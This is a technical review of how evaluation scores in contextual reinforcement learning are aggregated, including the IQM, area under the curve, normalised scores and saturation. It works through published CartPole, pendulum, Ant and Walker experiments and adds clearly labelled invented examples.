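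The new method changes the pole length during each training episode, although the tests keep it fixed. It raised the IQM from 410 to 463 for context-blind agents and from 429 to 468 for agents that received the length. It was only modestly better than ordinary training inside the training range and on shorter poles. On longer poles, agents with ordinary training tended to do best early on, then got worse around the middle of training as they specialised in the training lengths, and struggled to recover. The new method largely limited this decline. Someone who needs a policy for long poles would learn from the separate results for each range of lengths, but not from the IQM, that ordinary training can go on too long.

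### Equal averages on the pendulum

Giving the generalist the context is an obvious remedy for its losses, and Benjamins and colleagues tested this with concatenation agents. On a walking task where the viscosity of the surrounding fluid varied, these agents learned faster, reached a higher final score and failed in significantly fewer test contexts than the context-blind agent.

On pendulums 1 to 2.2 times the default length, average scores showed no meaningful difference between the concatenation agents and the context-blind agent. But over 200 test contexts, the concatenation agents did better in some unseen contexts, while the context-blind agent was "far superior on a slice of the instance set". The extra input changes which pendulums the agent can handle, but a reader who saw only the mean might think it changes nothing and choose the simpler agent.

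The published plot does not identify those pendulums because it is a histogram that groups test results by return, not length. The slice could consist of the longest rods, the shortest, or some of each. Failed training runs may also explain part of the context-blind agent's advantage. Each agent had 20 training runs, and some never learned a useful policy, especially when the agent received every context setting and not only the length. Plotting return against length, with a separate line for each run, would separate the effect of failed runs from that of difficult lengths.

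Other pendulum experiments have had clearer results. In their 2021 paper, Benjamins and colleagues used a different algorithm, DDPG, and drew each setting from a wide normal distribution around its default. Agents that received the context generally did better in training when gravity, length or mass varied. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (Iannotta, Yang and colleagues, 2025) varied the same three settings of CARL's pendulum in all seven possible combinations. In every combination, agents that received the true context, or an estimate of it from a learned model, clearly outscored the context-blind agent. The equal averages in the 2022 experiment are therefore not a general feature of the pendulum task, and may depend on the algorithm, the range of lengths or the failed runs.

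### Maps of two settings

The third experiment varies two CartPole settings together, pole length and update interval, and keeps both labels. The update interval is the simulated time between decisions, 0.02 seconds by default. With a longer interval, the pole tips further before the agent can correct it.

Benjamins and colleagues trained a context-blind agent and a concatenation agent ten times each, for 100,000 steps per run. They sampled 1,000 contexts for training and 1,000 for testing. Each run had five test episodes per context, for a total of 50,000 per agent and training region. They plotted the results as maps with one setting on each axis, divided each map into cells, and averaged the scores over runs. A blue outline marks the training region, and black dots mark places where the random sampling produced no context.

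They repeated the experiment with three shapes of training region, following a scheme from Kirk and colleagues:

| Shape | Settings during training | Region on the map |
|---|---|---|
| A | Both settings vary freely within their ranges | A rectangle |
| B | One setting varies widely while the other varies only a little | An L with thick arms |
| C | One setting varies while the other keeps a single value | An L made of two lines |

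Shapes B and C leave a space between the arms of the L, and contexts in that space test combinatorial interpolation. Kirk and colleagues expected every kind of generalisation to be harder with shape C than with shape B, because with C the agent never experiences both settings varying at once. All three shapes have the same number of training contexts but differ in the variety of those contexts.

With shape A, both agents did fairly well inside the training region and in fairly large areas outside it, though the concatenation agent did so over a larger area. Both struggled most when a long update interval was combined with an extreme pole length. Tests that changed only one setting at a time would have missed this combination.

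The context-blind agent generally did well at short intervals. Benjamins and colleagues attribute this to the agent being able to react sooner and more finely. The step limit may also partly explain the high scores at the shortest intervals. If an episode ends after 200 steps, it lasts four seconds at the default interval but only 0.4 seconds at a tenth of it, so a pole that starts nearly upright has little time to fall.

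The concatenation agent solved more of the contexts with long intervals than the context-blind agent did, and its advantage was largest under shape C, where training covered only the two lines. The authors call this counterintuitive, since they expected wider training regions to lead to wider generalisation, and they offer no explanation. The larger advantage does not necessarily mean that the concatenation agent improved under shape C, because the context-blind agent could have got worse. The concatenation agent's input is also slightly unclear. The paper names pole length and gravity, but gravity did not vary in this experiment, so this is presumably a slip for pole length and update interval. If it is not, the agent handled long intervals better than the context-blind agent without receiving the interval as input.

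The appendix has two further sets of maps, which pair gravity with each of the other settings. Their captions name the pendulum task, but the main text treats them as CartPole results, and the update interval is a CartPole setting. The pattern was similar but weaker with gravity and update interval. It reversed with gravity and pole length, and the context-blind agent did much better. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that the effects of gravity and pole length cancel out, so the agent does not need to know either.

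This can only be part of the explanation. To a good approximation, gravity tips the pole at a rate proportional to g/l, while a push on the cart rights it at a rate proportional to 1/l. If gravity and length both double, the pole tips as before but each push has half the effect. If gravity doubles and length halves, the two changes reinforce each other and the pole tips four times as strongly. Cancellation could therefore help along one diagonal of the map but not the other. Readers can check this on the map because it shows both gravity and length for each result, which an average over all contexts would not.

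In later sweeps, too, the best method depends on which setting is varied. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) compares a standard baseline with two other training methods, CSE and LDR, on a cart-and-pole task. All three performed similarly when the mass of the cart or the pole changed. LDR did best across pole lengths and CSE did best when the goal was far away, but the baseline beat both when gravity changed. According to the paper, the gravity values in the test were far outside the narrow range used in training.

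Appending the context helped clearly on one of CARL's three pairs of settings, helped a little on another and hurt on the third. Neither agent was reliable at combinatorial interpolation. Both could train on a range of pole lengths and a range of update intervals and still fail on new combinations of the two. Short training may be part of the reason, because 100,000 steps spread over 1,000 contexts is only 100 steps per context, or half an episode if episodes are capped at 200 steps. But the agents trained on the full rectangle had the same budget and did fairly well inside it, so short training alone is unlikely to explain the failures between the arms of the L.

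## Curves over one context variable, and how they are reduced to a score

When only one context variable changes, a researcher can plot a curve of return against it and see where performance starts to fall. But to compare several methods, most papers reduce each curve to a single number. They may take the area under the curve, or first rescale each return using the returns of reference agents in the same context. Either step can change which method looks best.

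### The Decision Adapter

In *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies*, Beukman and colleagues introduced the Decision Adapter, an alternative to appending the context to the observation. They argue that concatenation ignores a real difference between the two, since only the observation changes during an episode. In their design, the context goes to a separate network, the hypernetwork, whose outputs are the weights of a third, small network, the adapter. The adapter sits between two layers of the policy. If the earlier layer outputs h, the later one receives

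h + A(h; H(c))

where H is the hypernetwork, c the context and A the adapter. The observation therefore passes through a slightly different policy network in each context. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains all the parts together. Because every context shares the same hypernetwork, experience in one can improve behaviour in another.

Beukman and colleagues compared the adapter with a context-blind agent, a concatenation agent and two other designs, using 16 runs of each. Their main task is to push a point on a line towards zero. In each time step of length Δt, the point moves by c · a · Δt, where c is the context and a is the agent's push, which ranges from −1 to 1. If c is negative, the point moves against the push. An episode lasts 200 steps, and each step earns a reward of up to 1, depending on how close the point is to zero. The agents trained on c = −5, −1, 1 and 5 and were tested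 on 201 evenly spaced values from −10 to 10.

### The area under the curve

At each test value, the researchers average the return over five episodes, which gives a curve R(c). Their Average Evaluation Reward (AER) is the area under this curve divided by the width of the range:

AER = 1 / (c_max − c_min) · ∫ R(c) dc

The AER is the average height of the curve. On an even grid, it is almost the same as the plain mean over the test values. The adapter's AER was about 190 out of 200, which leaves little room for a serious failure. A small part of the shortfall is unavoidable because pushing has no effect at c = 0, so the point stays at its starting position and earns a reward of only 10 per episode.

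A lower AER is compatible with very different curves. Here are two invented agents on the same task:

| Agent | AER | Mean return, c from −10 to −5 | Mean return, c from −5 to 5 | Mean return, c from 5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat curve | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Collapse at one end | 150 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

The second agent is perfect on three quarters of the range and useless on the rest. Separate scores for interpolation and extrapolation would distinguish the two agents, because the second would get 200 for interpolation and 100 for extrapolation. But the 100 would not show that all the failures are on the positive side. Beukman and colleagues publish separate results for the training values, the range between them and the range beyond them. Every method except the context-blind agent did well on the training values, and the adapter did best in extrapolation.

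The AER also depends on where the test range ends. When the researchers trained on c = 1 and 5 and tested from 0 to 10, the context-blind agent did only slightly worse than the concatenation agent. It failed completely when both training and testing included negative values, because a negative c acts like a reversed motor. An agent that scored 200 for every positive c and 0 for every negative c would have an AER of 200 on the first range and 100 on the second.

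Even within a fixed range, the area may give little weight to the contexts that matter most. In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant had to walk with different body masses. The agents trained on masses of 5, 35 and 75 and were tested on 200 evenly spaced masses from 0.5 to 100. The plot of distance against mass shows that the context-blind agent did worse than the others because it could not walk well with both light and heavy bodies. The standard mass is 5, but masses from 0.5 to 10 occupy less than a tenth of the range. An agent that failed at all of these masses could still get 90% of the highest possible AER.

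On CartPole, the researchers trained on pole lengths of 1, 4 and 6 and tested 301 lengths from 0.1 to 10. The context-blind agent eventually generalised about as well as the others, but it needed more than 600,000 training steps to reach an average of 400 out of 500, while the adapter and the concatenation agent needed fewer than 100,000. The curve plots the AER against training time, so it does not show which lengths took longest to learn.

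The adapter had no clear advantage over concatenation on this task until Beukman and colleagues added irrelevant inputs to the context, which they set to 1 in training and 0 in testing. The adapter with 100 irrelevant inputs still did much better than the concatenation agent with 20.

A curve over pole mass shows that the adapter is sensitive to how context values are scaled. The agents were trained on a single small mass (the paper gives both 0.1 and 0.01, and the second fits its description better). The researchers divided each context value by a constant before feeding it to the network. When the constant was 0.01, a test mass of 1 entered the network as 100. The concatenation agent then failed to generalise at all, and the adapter did worse than the context-blind agent. With a constant of 1 and the same training mass, both did much better. The failure therefore came largely from the input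 scaling, and not only from the physics of heavy poles.

Benad and colleagues use the abbreviation AER differently in the version of their paper titled *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Zero-Shot Actuator Inversion*. They use the Decision Adapter as a baseline and cite the 2023 paper for AER, but they apply the term to their average over the 20 sampled contexts in each set. The 2023 AER covers one continuous range, including the training values, so the two numbers are not comparable.

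An estimate of the second invented agent's AER from 20 random values of c would have a standard error of about 19 points, while the estimate for the flat curve would always be exactly 150. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* similarly warns that evaluating on a sparse set of contexts saves computation but can lead to selecting the wrong model.

### Scores relative to a reference agent

*Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) studies agents that have to infer the context from experience. An encoder network condenses recent transitions (a state, an action and the state that followed) into two numbers, which the policy receives as extra input. An existing method first trains the encoder to predict the next state, then freezes it and trains the policy. Ndir and colleagues train both together, so the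 encoder learns whatever helps the policy act.

They tested the agents on four CARL tasks, varying one setting in each: the time step in CartPole, the length of the pendulum, the torso mass of Ant, and the engine power in MountainCar, where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill. Each setting had 10 or 11 test values, and 10 runs of 20 episodes each gave 200 returns per value.

The researchers rescaled every return using two reference agents in the same context:

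normalised score = (return − random agent's return) / (default agent's return − random agent's return)

The default agent trained only on the task's default context. It is not a specialist in the context under test, so a score of 1 means doing as well as an agent that never trained on any variation. The formula works well as long as the default agent clearly beats the random one. Invented pendulum returns show what can happen otherwise:

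| Context | Random agent | Default agent | Tested agent | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default length | −1,200 | −200 | −300 | 0.9 |
| Long rod, default agent slightly better than random | −1,500 | −1,490 | −1,300 | 20 |
| Long rod, default agent slightly worse than random | −1,500 | −1,510 | −1,300 | −20 |
| The same, with a worse tested agent | −1,500 | −1,510 | −1,600 | 10 |

The tested agent does equally well in the second and third rows, but a 20-point change in the default agent's return moves the tested agent's score from 20 to −20. In the last two rows, the worse agent gets the higher score. This happens whenever the default agent does worse than random. If the two reference returns are nearly equal, the sign of the score can depend on chance.

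The test values in the study make such cases likely. The pendulum lengths range from 0.01 to 10, and the default is 1. Under the standard pendulum's settings, no policy can swing the longest rod up from rest at the bottom. Reaching the top takes energy equivalent to ½ω² = 3, where ω is the rod's speed at the bottom, and full torque accelerates the rod by only 0.06 radians per second squared. Below that energy, its speed is at most 2.45 radians per second, so in a ten-second episode it travels less than 25 radians and gains less than 1.5 of the 3 it needs. The random and default agents both fail from that position, so their returns may be very close.

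MountainCar has a test value where the engine power is 0, so no agent can climb the hill. The standard continuous version of the task subtracts 0.1 times the square of the throttle from the reward at every step. Over 999 steps, random throttle loses about 33 points and constant full throttle about 100. If the default agent uses full throttle, an agent that uses as much energy scores 1, while an agent that does nothing, which is the best choice here, scores −0.5.

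Ndir and colleagues condensed the scores with the IQM, which gives some protection against extreme values. Six of the ten pendulum lengths lie outside the training range, so each provides a sixth of the extrapolation scores. Trimming a quarter from each end can remove one length with huge positive scores, but not two. Their results were as follows, where "joint" is the new method and "separate" the existing one:

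| Task | Encoder training | Interpolation | Extrapolation | All test values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Joint | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| CartPole | Separate | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Pendulum | Joint | 1.01 | −0.03 | 0.38 |
| Pendulum | Separate | 0.47 | −0.48 | −0.10 |
| MountainCar | Joint | 0.32 | −0.12 | 0.09 |
| MountainCar | Separate | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Ant | Joint | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
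| Ant | Separate | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Joint training has an overall pendulum score of 0.38, which is not typical of either part of the range. The agent matches the default agent inside the training range and scores close to random play outside it. On CartPole, joint training's overall score is lower than its score on either part. A plain mean would lie between the two scores, but pooling the two parts changes which scores the IQM trims.

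Ant's scores are slightly higher in extrapolation than in interpolation, but this does not mean the robot walks better with unfamiliar masses. The default agent's return also changes with mass, so dividing by it can hide a decline that the curve should show. If the default agent's return fell from 2,000 to 1,000 at some heavy mass, and the tested agent's fell from 2,080 to 1,060, the normalised score would rise from 1.04 to 1.06 (taking the random agent's return as 0), even though the tested agent earned about half as much.

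Separate training scores higher than joint training only on MountainCar, even though joint training accumulated about five times as much reward there during training. The normalisation may partly explain this. Five of the 11 test values are negative, which reverses the engine. If the default agent trained with a positive power, its attempts to accelerate will slow the car down, and it may well earn less than random play. An agent that climbs the hill would then get a negative score. Ndir and colleagues also plot the distribution of raw returns at every test value, which is a safer basis for comparing the methods because it involves no division.

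The spacing of the test values also affects the score. Each pendulum length is roughly twice the previous one, and each counts equally in the pooled scores. Suppose an agent scores 1 at the seven lengths up to 1 and 0 at the three longer ones. Its mean is 0.7. The area under its curve, with straight lines between the points, gives an average height of only 0.16, because more than half of the axis lies between the last two lengths. On a logarithmic axis, the average height is 0.72. A paper that reports an area should therefore state the scale of the axis.

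### Training in a single context

Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar published their curves without condensing them. Their method in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, context sample enhancement (CSE), is meant for cases where training is possible in only one context but the equations of the task are known. From the equations, they calculate how a small change Δc in the context would have changed the result of each recorded step. If the step led to state s′, the adjusted state is

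s′ + (∂s′/∂c) · Δc

They adjust the reward in a similar way and train the agent on the altered steps as if they came from the nearby context.

The adjustment treats effects as changing in a straight line, which is accurate only over short distances. On a pendulum, a torque's effect is proportional to 1/l². Starting from a length of 1, the straight-line estimate of the effect falls to 0.80 at a length of 1.1, where the true value is 0.83. At 1.2 the estimate is 0.60 and the true value 0.69, so doubling the distance makes the error nearly four times as large. At 2 the estimate is −1, as if the torque pushed backwards, while the true value is 0.25. More generally, Chapman and colleagues prove that for smooth tasks and a fixed policy, the error in an action's estimated value is at most proportional to the square of the distance from the training context. In training, they keep the changes to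 a distance of 0.1.

They compared CSE with ordinary training in the single context (the baseline) and with local domain randomisation (LDR), which runs the simulator in contexts up to 0.1 away instead of calculating the changes. Unlike the domain randomisation described earlier, all three methods gave the agent the context as input. The curves show the average of ten policies per method, with 95% confidence intervals. The tasks include a pendulum that has to settle at an angle set by a target torque, a two-legged "cheetah" that has to run at a target speed, and an Ant that has to run in a given direction:

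| Setting | Training value | Results along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, target torque | 0 | CSE and LDR beat the baseline; CSE is far ahead of LDR above 0.6 |
| Pendulum, mass | 1 | All similar up to about 1.6; above that the baseline is best and LDR worst |
| Cheetah, target speed | 2 | From 0 to 2, CSE and LDR stay close to their level at 2 while the baseline declines; above 2.6 the baseline is best |
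| Ant, direction | 0 radians | CSE is similar to LDR in most directions but worse between 3.5 and 5 radians |

The cheetah's target speed can fall by 2 with little loss for CSE and LDR, but a rise of 0.6 is enough to put the baseline ahead, so distance from the training value does not explain these results by itself. Faster running may be harder, but that would not explain why the baseline performs better. CSE and LDR may teach the policy how to respond to small changes in its context input, and the policy may then extrapolate that response too far. The same could have happened with heavy pendulums and in the gravity results on the cart-and-pole task.

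The Ant's weak region is also lopsided. It covers directions between 3.5 and 5 radians, which are 73° to 159° from the training direction on one side, and Chapman and colleagues report no similar region on the other side. Since the robot's body is roughly symmetrical, the weakness may reflect what these ten policies happened to learn rather than a general limit of the method.

For the cheetah, an area score would depend heavily on the highest speed tested. CSE and LDR would lead the baseline if the range ended at 2.6, but their lead would shrink as the range extended to higher speeds.

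## Dreamer on CartPole and Walker: one extrapolation score taken apart

Prasanna and colleagues report their results as an aggregate score, a table with a score for each experiment, and plots of the return in each context. One method has the best aggregate score for extrapolation, but the table shows that it trails another method in four of twelve experiments, and the plots show that its clearest advantage is on long poles.

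### Four versions of Dreamer

All the agents use DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains a neural network, called a world model, to predict how the environment will respond to the agent's actions. The policy trains on sequences that the world model generates, so it needs less experience of the real task.

Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025), who later extended this work in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, describe how the model works. It represents the situation at time t by a memory h and a random part z. The memory depends on the previous step and the action a:

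hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

An encoder computes z from the memory h and the current observation. Other networks use h and z to predict the observation, the reward and whether the episode continues. Practice sequences have no observations, so the model draws z from a prediction based on h alone. Prasanna and colleagues compare the model to a video game, where the memory is the state of the game engine, z is the output of its random number generator, and the observation network draws the screen. The context is like a difficulty setting, which stays fixed during play.

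They compare four agents:

| Agent | Training contexts | Where the context enters |
|---|---|---|
| Default-only | The default context | Nowhere |
| Context-blind | Many | Nowhere |
| Concatenation | Many | The encoder, together with the observation |
| cRSSM | Many | The memory update, the prediction networks and the policy |

The concatenation agent has a particular weakness in Dreamer. Only the encoder receives the context, and the encoder plays no part in practice sequences. The model therefore has to carry the pole length, say, in its memory for all 15 steps of a sequence, and if it loses the value, the policy loses it too. The contextual recurrent state-space model (cRSSM), which is the paper's new method, avoids this by supplying the context c at every step:

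hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, c)

### Test regions and reference returns

The experiments use two tasks from the CARL library, CartPole and Walker, a simulated two-legged robot that has to walk forwards. Each has two context variables:

| Task | Variable | Training range | Test values outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Gravity | 4.9 to 14.7 | 0.98 to 3.92, and 15.68 to 19.6 |
| CartPole | Pole length | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.1 to 0.3, and 0.8 to 1.0 |
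| Walker | Motor strength | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.1 to 0.4, and 1.6 to 2.0 |

The agents trained either on 100 values of one variable, with the other at its default, or on 100 pairs of values. They observed either camera images or features, which are direct measurements of the system's state. Two tasks, two kinds of input and three choices of what to vary give twelve experiments. Each agent had ten training runs and 50 test episodes per context.

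When both variables change, there are three test regions: interpolation, extrapolation (here with both values outside the training range) and a mixed region, with one value inside and the other outside. Authors disagree on whether the mixed region counts as extrapolation, so scoring it separately makes the results usable under either definition. Kirk and colleagues expected two unfamiliar values to be harder than one, and all four agents did score higher in the mixed region than in extrapolation, on both tasks and with both kinds of input.

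A pole of length 0.9 under default gravity counts as extrapolation if the agent trained on varied lengths only, but belongs to the mixed region if it trained on varied lengths and gravities. The aggregate extrapolation score therefore pools contexts with one unfamiliar value and contexts with two.

Prasanna and colleagues allow for differences in difficulty by rescaling each return so that a random policy scores 0 and a specialist scores 1. This is safer than using a default agent as the upper reference point, as Ndir and colleagues do, because a specialist should clearly beat random play wherever the task is solvable. But a score of 1 is a demanding target, because the specialist's return is the best of five runs, and an agent that matched a typical specialist would score less than 1. The specialists also observed features even when the agents under test observed images, so an image-based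 score includes any loss from interpreting images.

Some test contexts had no specialist of their own, so the researchers used the nearest one. Suppose the best possible return at a motor strength of 0.2 is 400, and the nearest specialist trained at 0.4 and earned 800. If random play earns nothing, a perfect agent at 0.2 would score only 400/800, or 0.5. This error affects all agents in a context alike, so it does not change their ranking there, but it can distort the shape of a curve across contexts.

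The score also depends on which policy sets its zero point. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) examines the usual scale for ProcGen, a set of video games with generated levels. Zero on that scale comes from a policy trained without seeing its observations, and random play usually scores lower, for example −0.34 on the test levels of the game CoinRun. Prasanna and colleagues use the best of five random policies as their zero, so an average random policy would score slightly below 0.

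### From the aggregate to pole lengths

Prasanna and colleagues report that cRSSM had the best aggregate IQM in every test region. These are the IQMs for extrapolation in the twelve experiments:

| Task and input | Varied | Default-only | Context-blind | Concatenation | cRSSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, features | Gravity | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CartPole, features | Length | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
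| CartPole, features | Both | 0.945 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.997 |
| CartPole, images | Gravity | 0.938 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| CartPole, images | Length | 0.059 | 0.169 | 0.210 | 0.374 |
| CartPole, images | Both | 0.038 | 0.149 | 0.257 | 0.334 |
| Walker, features | Gravity | 0.561 | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.806 |
| Walker, features | Strength | 0.479 | 0.571 | 0.597 | 0.674 |
| Walker, features | Both | 0.520 | 0.764 | 0.727 | 0.677 |
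| Walker, images | Gravity | 0.546 | 0.708 | 0.733 | 0.710 |
| Walker, images | Strength | 0.461 | 0.571 | 0.635 | 0.623 |
| Walker, images | Both | 0.503 | 0.666 | 0.724 | 0.691 |

With images, cRSSM's lead over the concatenation agent comes entirely from CartPole, because the concatenation agent is ahead in all three Walker experiments. Within CartPole, the lead depends on pole length varying, since all three agents trained on many contexts score at least 0.995 when only gravity varies.

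When pole length varies and the input is images, the same three agents all score 1.000 in interpolation, while the default-only agent scores 0.677. Outside the training range, the scores fall to 0.374 or less. An interpolation score of 1.000 does not rule out failures, because the IQM drops the lowest quarter of scores. Ten of an agent's 40 scores (four test lengths, ten runs each) could be zero.

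Prasanna and colleagues plot return against pole length for this experiment, shading the training range and including specialist and random returns for comparison. They report that both agents that receive the length outperform the context-blind agent, particularly on longer poles, and that cRSSM does best. An extrapolation score can't show that the advantage is larger on longer poles, because it pools five lengths below the training range with five above it.

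However, the score adds to the plot by showing that cRSSM has not solved extrapolation in either direction, despite its advantage on long poles. An agent that reliably solved all five short poles, or all five long ones, and never scored below 0 would have an IQM of at least 0.5, whereas cRSSM has 0.374.

The table also suggests that the agents fail because they have trouble interpreting images of unfamiliar poles. The default-only agent, which trained on a single pole length, scored 0.995 on lengths outside the range when given features but 0.059 when given images. The physics is identical in the two experiments, so the new poles cannot be too hard to balance. Gravity is not visible in the images, which would explain why unfamiliar gravity did so little harm.

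Prasanna and colleagues looked at this more directly by having the world models redraw images of poles 0.1 and 1.0 long. The concatenation agent's model drew the shortest or longest pole from its training range instead. The cRSSM model drew a blurred but shorter pole for 0.1, and for 1.0 it added pixels to the longest pole it had seen. They attribute the concatenation model's limits to its latent state, which stores everything, including the context, in discrete categories. This explanation fits cRSSM's advantage on long poles, but it rests on a handful of pictures and doesn't explain why the advantage is smaller on short poles, which cRSSM also redrew better.

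A low return can mean that the world model predicts badly or that the policy acts badly on good predictions. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) measured prediction error separately in each context. They trained models in one room of a four-room grid and tested them in the others, where the rules of movement were the same. Errors increased in the new rooms when the models observed their global position and direction, but were much more stable when they observed distances to nearby obstacles. Mesbah and Wu call the distances an optimistic case because this format suits the kind of change they tested. As with CartPole, the effect of a new context depended heavily on the form of the observations.

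Scores for the mixed region can also combine two very different results. With images and both CartPole variables changing, cRSSM scores 0.826 there, against 0.701 for the context-blind agent. The region contains familiar poles under unfamiliar gravity and unfamiliar poles under familiar gravity. Judging by the experiments with one variable, the agents probably solve nearly all the cases with familiar poles and fail on many with unfamiliar poles. The share of each kind is uncertain because the published list of gravities for the two-variable tests is probably incomplete. It has none inside the training range, although the paper reports interpolation scores for these tests.

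### A reversal on Walker

When Walker agents observe features and only one variable changes, cRSSM extrapolates best. It scores 0.042 higher than the context-blind agent when gravity changes and 0.103 higher when motor strength changes. When both change, cRSSM scores 0.677, compared with 0.764 for the context-blind agent and 0.727 for the concatenation agent. On these numbers, an agent that receives no context would be the better choice for a robot that must handle unfamiliar gravity and unfamiliar motors at once.

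The reversal does not show in the average over the three experiments, which is 0.719 for cRSSM and 0.700 for the context-blind agent. It does not show in the paper's discussion either, which ranks cRSSM first on Walker with features. cRSSM ranks first on interpolation in all three experiments, but on extrapolation in only two.

The cause of the reversal is less clear. Röder and colleagues think agents that receive the true context may overfit to the values they trained on. A context-blind Dreamer never receives an unfamiliar context value as input, and its memory lets it infer something about gravity and motor strength from how the robot moves. But this would also apply when only one variable changes, and cRSSM does better in that case. Two unfamiliar inputs may hurt performance more than one, though the experiment was not designed to test that.

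The order of the agents also changed with the length of training. After 100,000 steps instead of 500,000, cRSSM was ahead in the two-variable extrapolation test, with 0.447 against 0.401 for the context-blind agent. The sizes of the scores are not comparable between the two training lengths because they use different specialists.

Röder and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten new runs per agent. In extrapolation on Walker with features, cRSSM scored 0.749 and the concatenation agent 0.702. Their own agent, which infers the context from recent experience, scored 0.781. They report this as 4.0% better than the context-blind agent, which must therefore have scored about 0.751, almost the same as cRSSM. These scores pool tests with one and two unfamiliar values, so they neither confirm nor refute the reversal, but they suggest that receiving the true context helps little with extrapolation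 on this task.

In the mixed region, the new runs contradict the original ones. Prasanna and colleagues' cRSSM scored 0.820, behind the context-blind agent's 0.843, while Röder and colleagues found cRSSM leading with 0.872. With ten runs per agent, gaps of 0.02 or 0.03 are too small to support a ranking.

### What saturated experiments do to the IQM

An experiment is saturated when all the methods score so close to the maximum that they are hard to tell apart. Extrapolation on CartPole with features is close to saturated, with the three agents that trained on many contexts scoring from 0.970 to 1.000.

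Saturated experiments shrink the differences between agents in a plain average. On Walker with features, cRSSM's average lead over the context-blind agent is 0.019. Including the three CartPole experiments reduces the lead to 0.012 and raises both agents' averages from about 0.7 to about 0.85. A reader could conclude that both agents extrapolate well and almost equally, even though the high scores come mostly from CartPole, which was too easy. Agarwal and colleagues' probability of improvement has a similar problem, because ties on saturated tasks move it towards 0.5.

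The CartPole scores also affect which Walker scores count towards the IQM. Going by the listed test values, and assuming that the two-variable tests use every pair, extrapolation covers 55 contexts for CartPole and 48 for Walker. If every context and run contributes a score, there are 550 scores for CartPole and 480 for Walker, and the IQM drops the lowest 257. With features, nearly all of those 257 would come from Walker, so the IQM would discard the worse half of the Walker scores. Averaging over contexts first has the same effect, because it leaves 30 scores per task and the lowest 15 would nearly all be Walker's.

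This can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, two agents each have ten scores on a hard task and ten scores of 1 on an easy one. On the hard task, agent A scores 0.9 five times and 0.3 five times, while agent B always scores 0.7:

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQM on the hard task | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |
| IQM on both tasks together | 0.95 | 0.85 | A |
| Mean on both tasks together | 0.80 | 0.85 | B |

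On the hard task alone, the IQM includes some of A's failures. When the easy task is added, its scores fill the top half, so all five failures fall into the lowest quarter, which the IQM discards. Adding the easy task therefore changes which agent has the higher IQM, even though it provides no information about which agent is better.

Something like this may have happened in the mixed region. With features, all three agents that trained on many contexts score 1.000 on CartPole there. On Walker, the context-blind agent scores 0.843, the concatenation agent 0.830 and cRSSM 0.820. The aggregate includes only these two experiments, and cRSSM ties in one and comes last in the other. But Prasanna and colleagues state that cRSSM beats the concatenation agent on aggregate in every region. These results can both be correct if cRSSM's better Walker scores were higher than the other agents' and its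 worse ones lower, as with agent A. Checking this would require the scores of individual runs.

Recent papers in neighbouring fields deal with saturation more openly. *SOAR* (2026), which tests a way of generating robot actions on 53 tasks, reports that several methods score close to the maximum on most of the easy tasks, and that its overall gain comes mainly from the other tasks. *AGAR* (2026), which studies programs that language models improve step by step, labels a task as saturated if all four experimental conditions score within 1% of each other. It applied this rule before ranking the conditions, which prevents researchers from discarding tasks that are inconvenient for their method.

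Applied to the three agents that trained on many contexts, the 1% rule would remove only one of the three feature-based CartPole experiments from the extrapolation results, the one that varies gravity. The other two have spreads of 0.013 and 0.027, so a slightly looser threshold would remove one or both. Removing these experiments would also discard the useful finding that an agent with direct measurements of the cart and pole hardly needs to know the pole's length. Scoring each task separately keeps that finding, and the CartPole results then don't affect which Walker results count.

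## A task with two coefficients: heatmaps that locate the failure

A curve can show only one continuous context variable. For tasks with two, Benad and colleagues publish heatmaps, and their most instructive case is a small task called ODE (ordinary differential equation). It belongs to their Actuator Inversion Benchmark, which includes many tasks where a change of context alters or reverses the effect of the agent's actions. They use the benchmark to test their agent, DMA*-SH, which infers the context from its recent steps and adjusts part of its policy network accordingly.

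### Why the right action depends on the context

ODE adds a second coefficient to the point-pushing task from *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies*. The agent still has to keep the point's position x near zero, but an action a now moves the point at the rate

c₁·a + c₂·a²

where the coefficients c₁ and c₂ are the context.

Suppose x is positive, so the agent needs a negative rate, and both coefficients are also positive. The rate equals a·(c₁ + c₂·a), which is negative only if a lies between −c₁/c₂ and 0. x falls fastest in the middle of that interval, at a = −c₁/(2c₂), where the rate is −c₁²/(4c₂). If c₁ is negative instead, the interval runs from 0 to −c₁/c₂, which is now positive, so every action that lowered x before now raises it.

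Contexts with the same signs can still differ in difficulty:

| Context | Actions that lower x | Fastest descent | Rate at a = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ = 10, c₂ = 6 | −1.67 to 0 | −4.17, at a = −0.83 | −4 |
| c₁ = 6, c₂ = 9 | −0.67 to 0 | −1, at a = −0.33 | +3 |

In the first context, an agent that pushes as hard as it can (a = −1) does almost as well as possible. In the second, the same push moves the point the wrong way, and even the best action moves it only a quarter as fast. Speed affects the return because the original task gives a reward of 1 per step only when x is within 0.05 of zero, and at most 0.5 otherwise. An agent that takes 20 of its 200 steps to reach that range cannot score more than 190.

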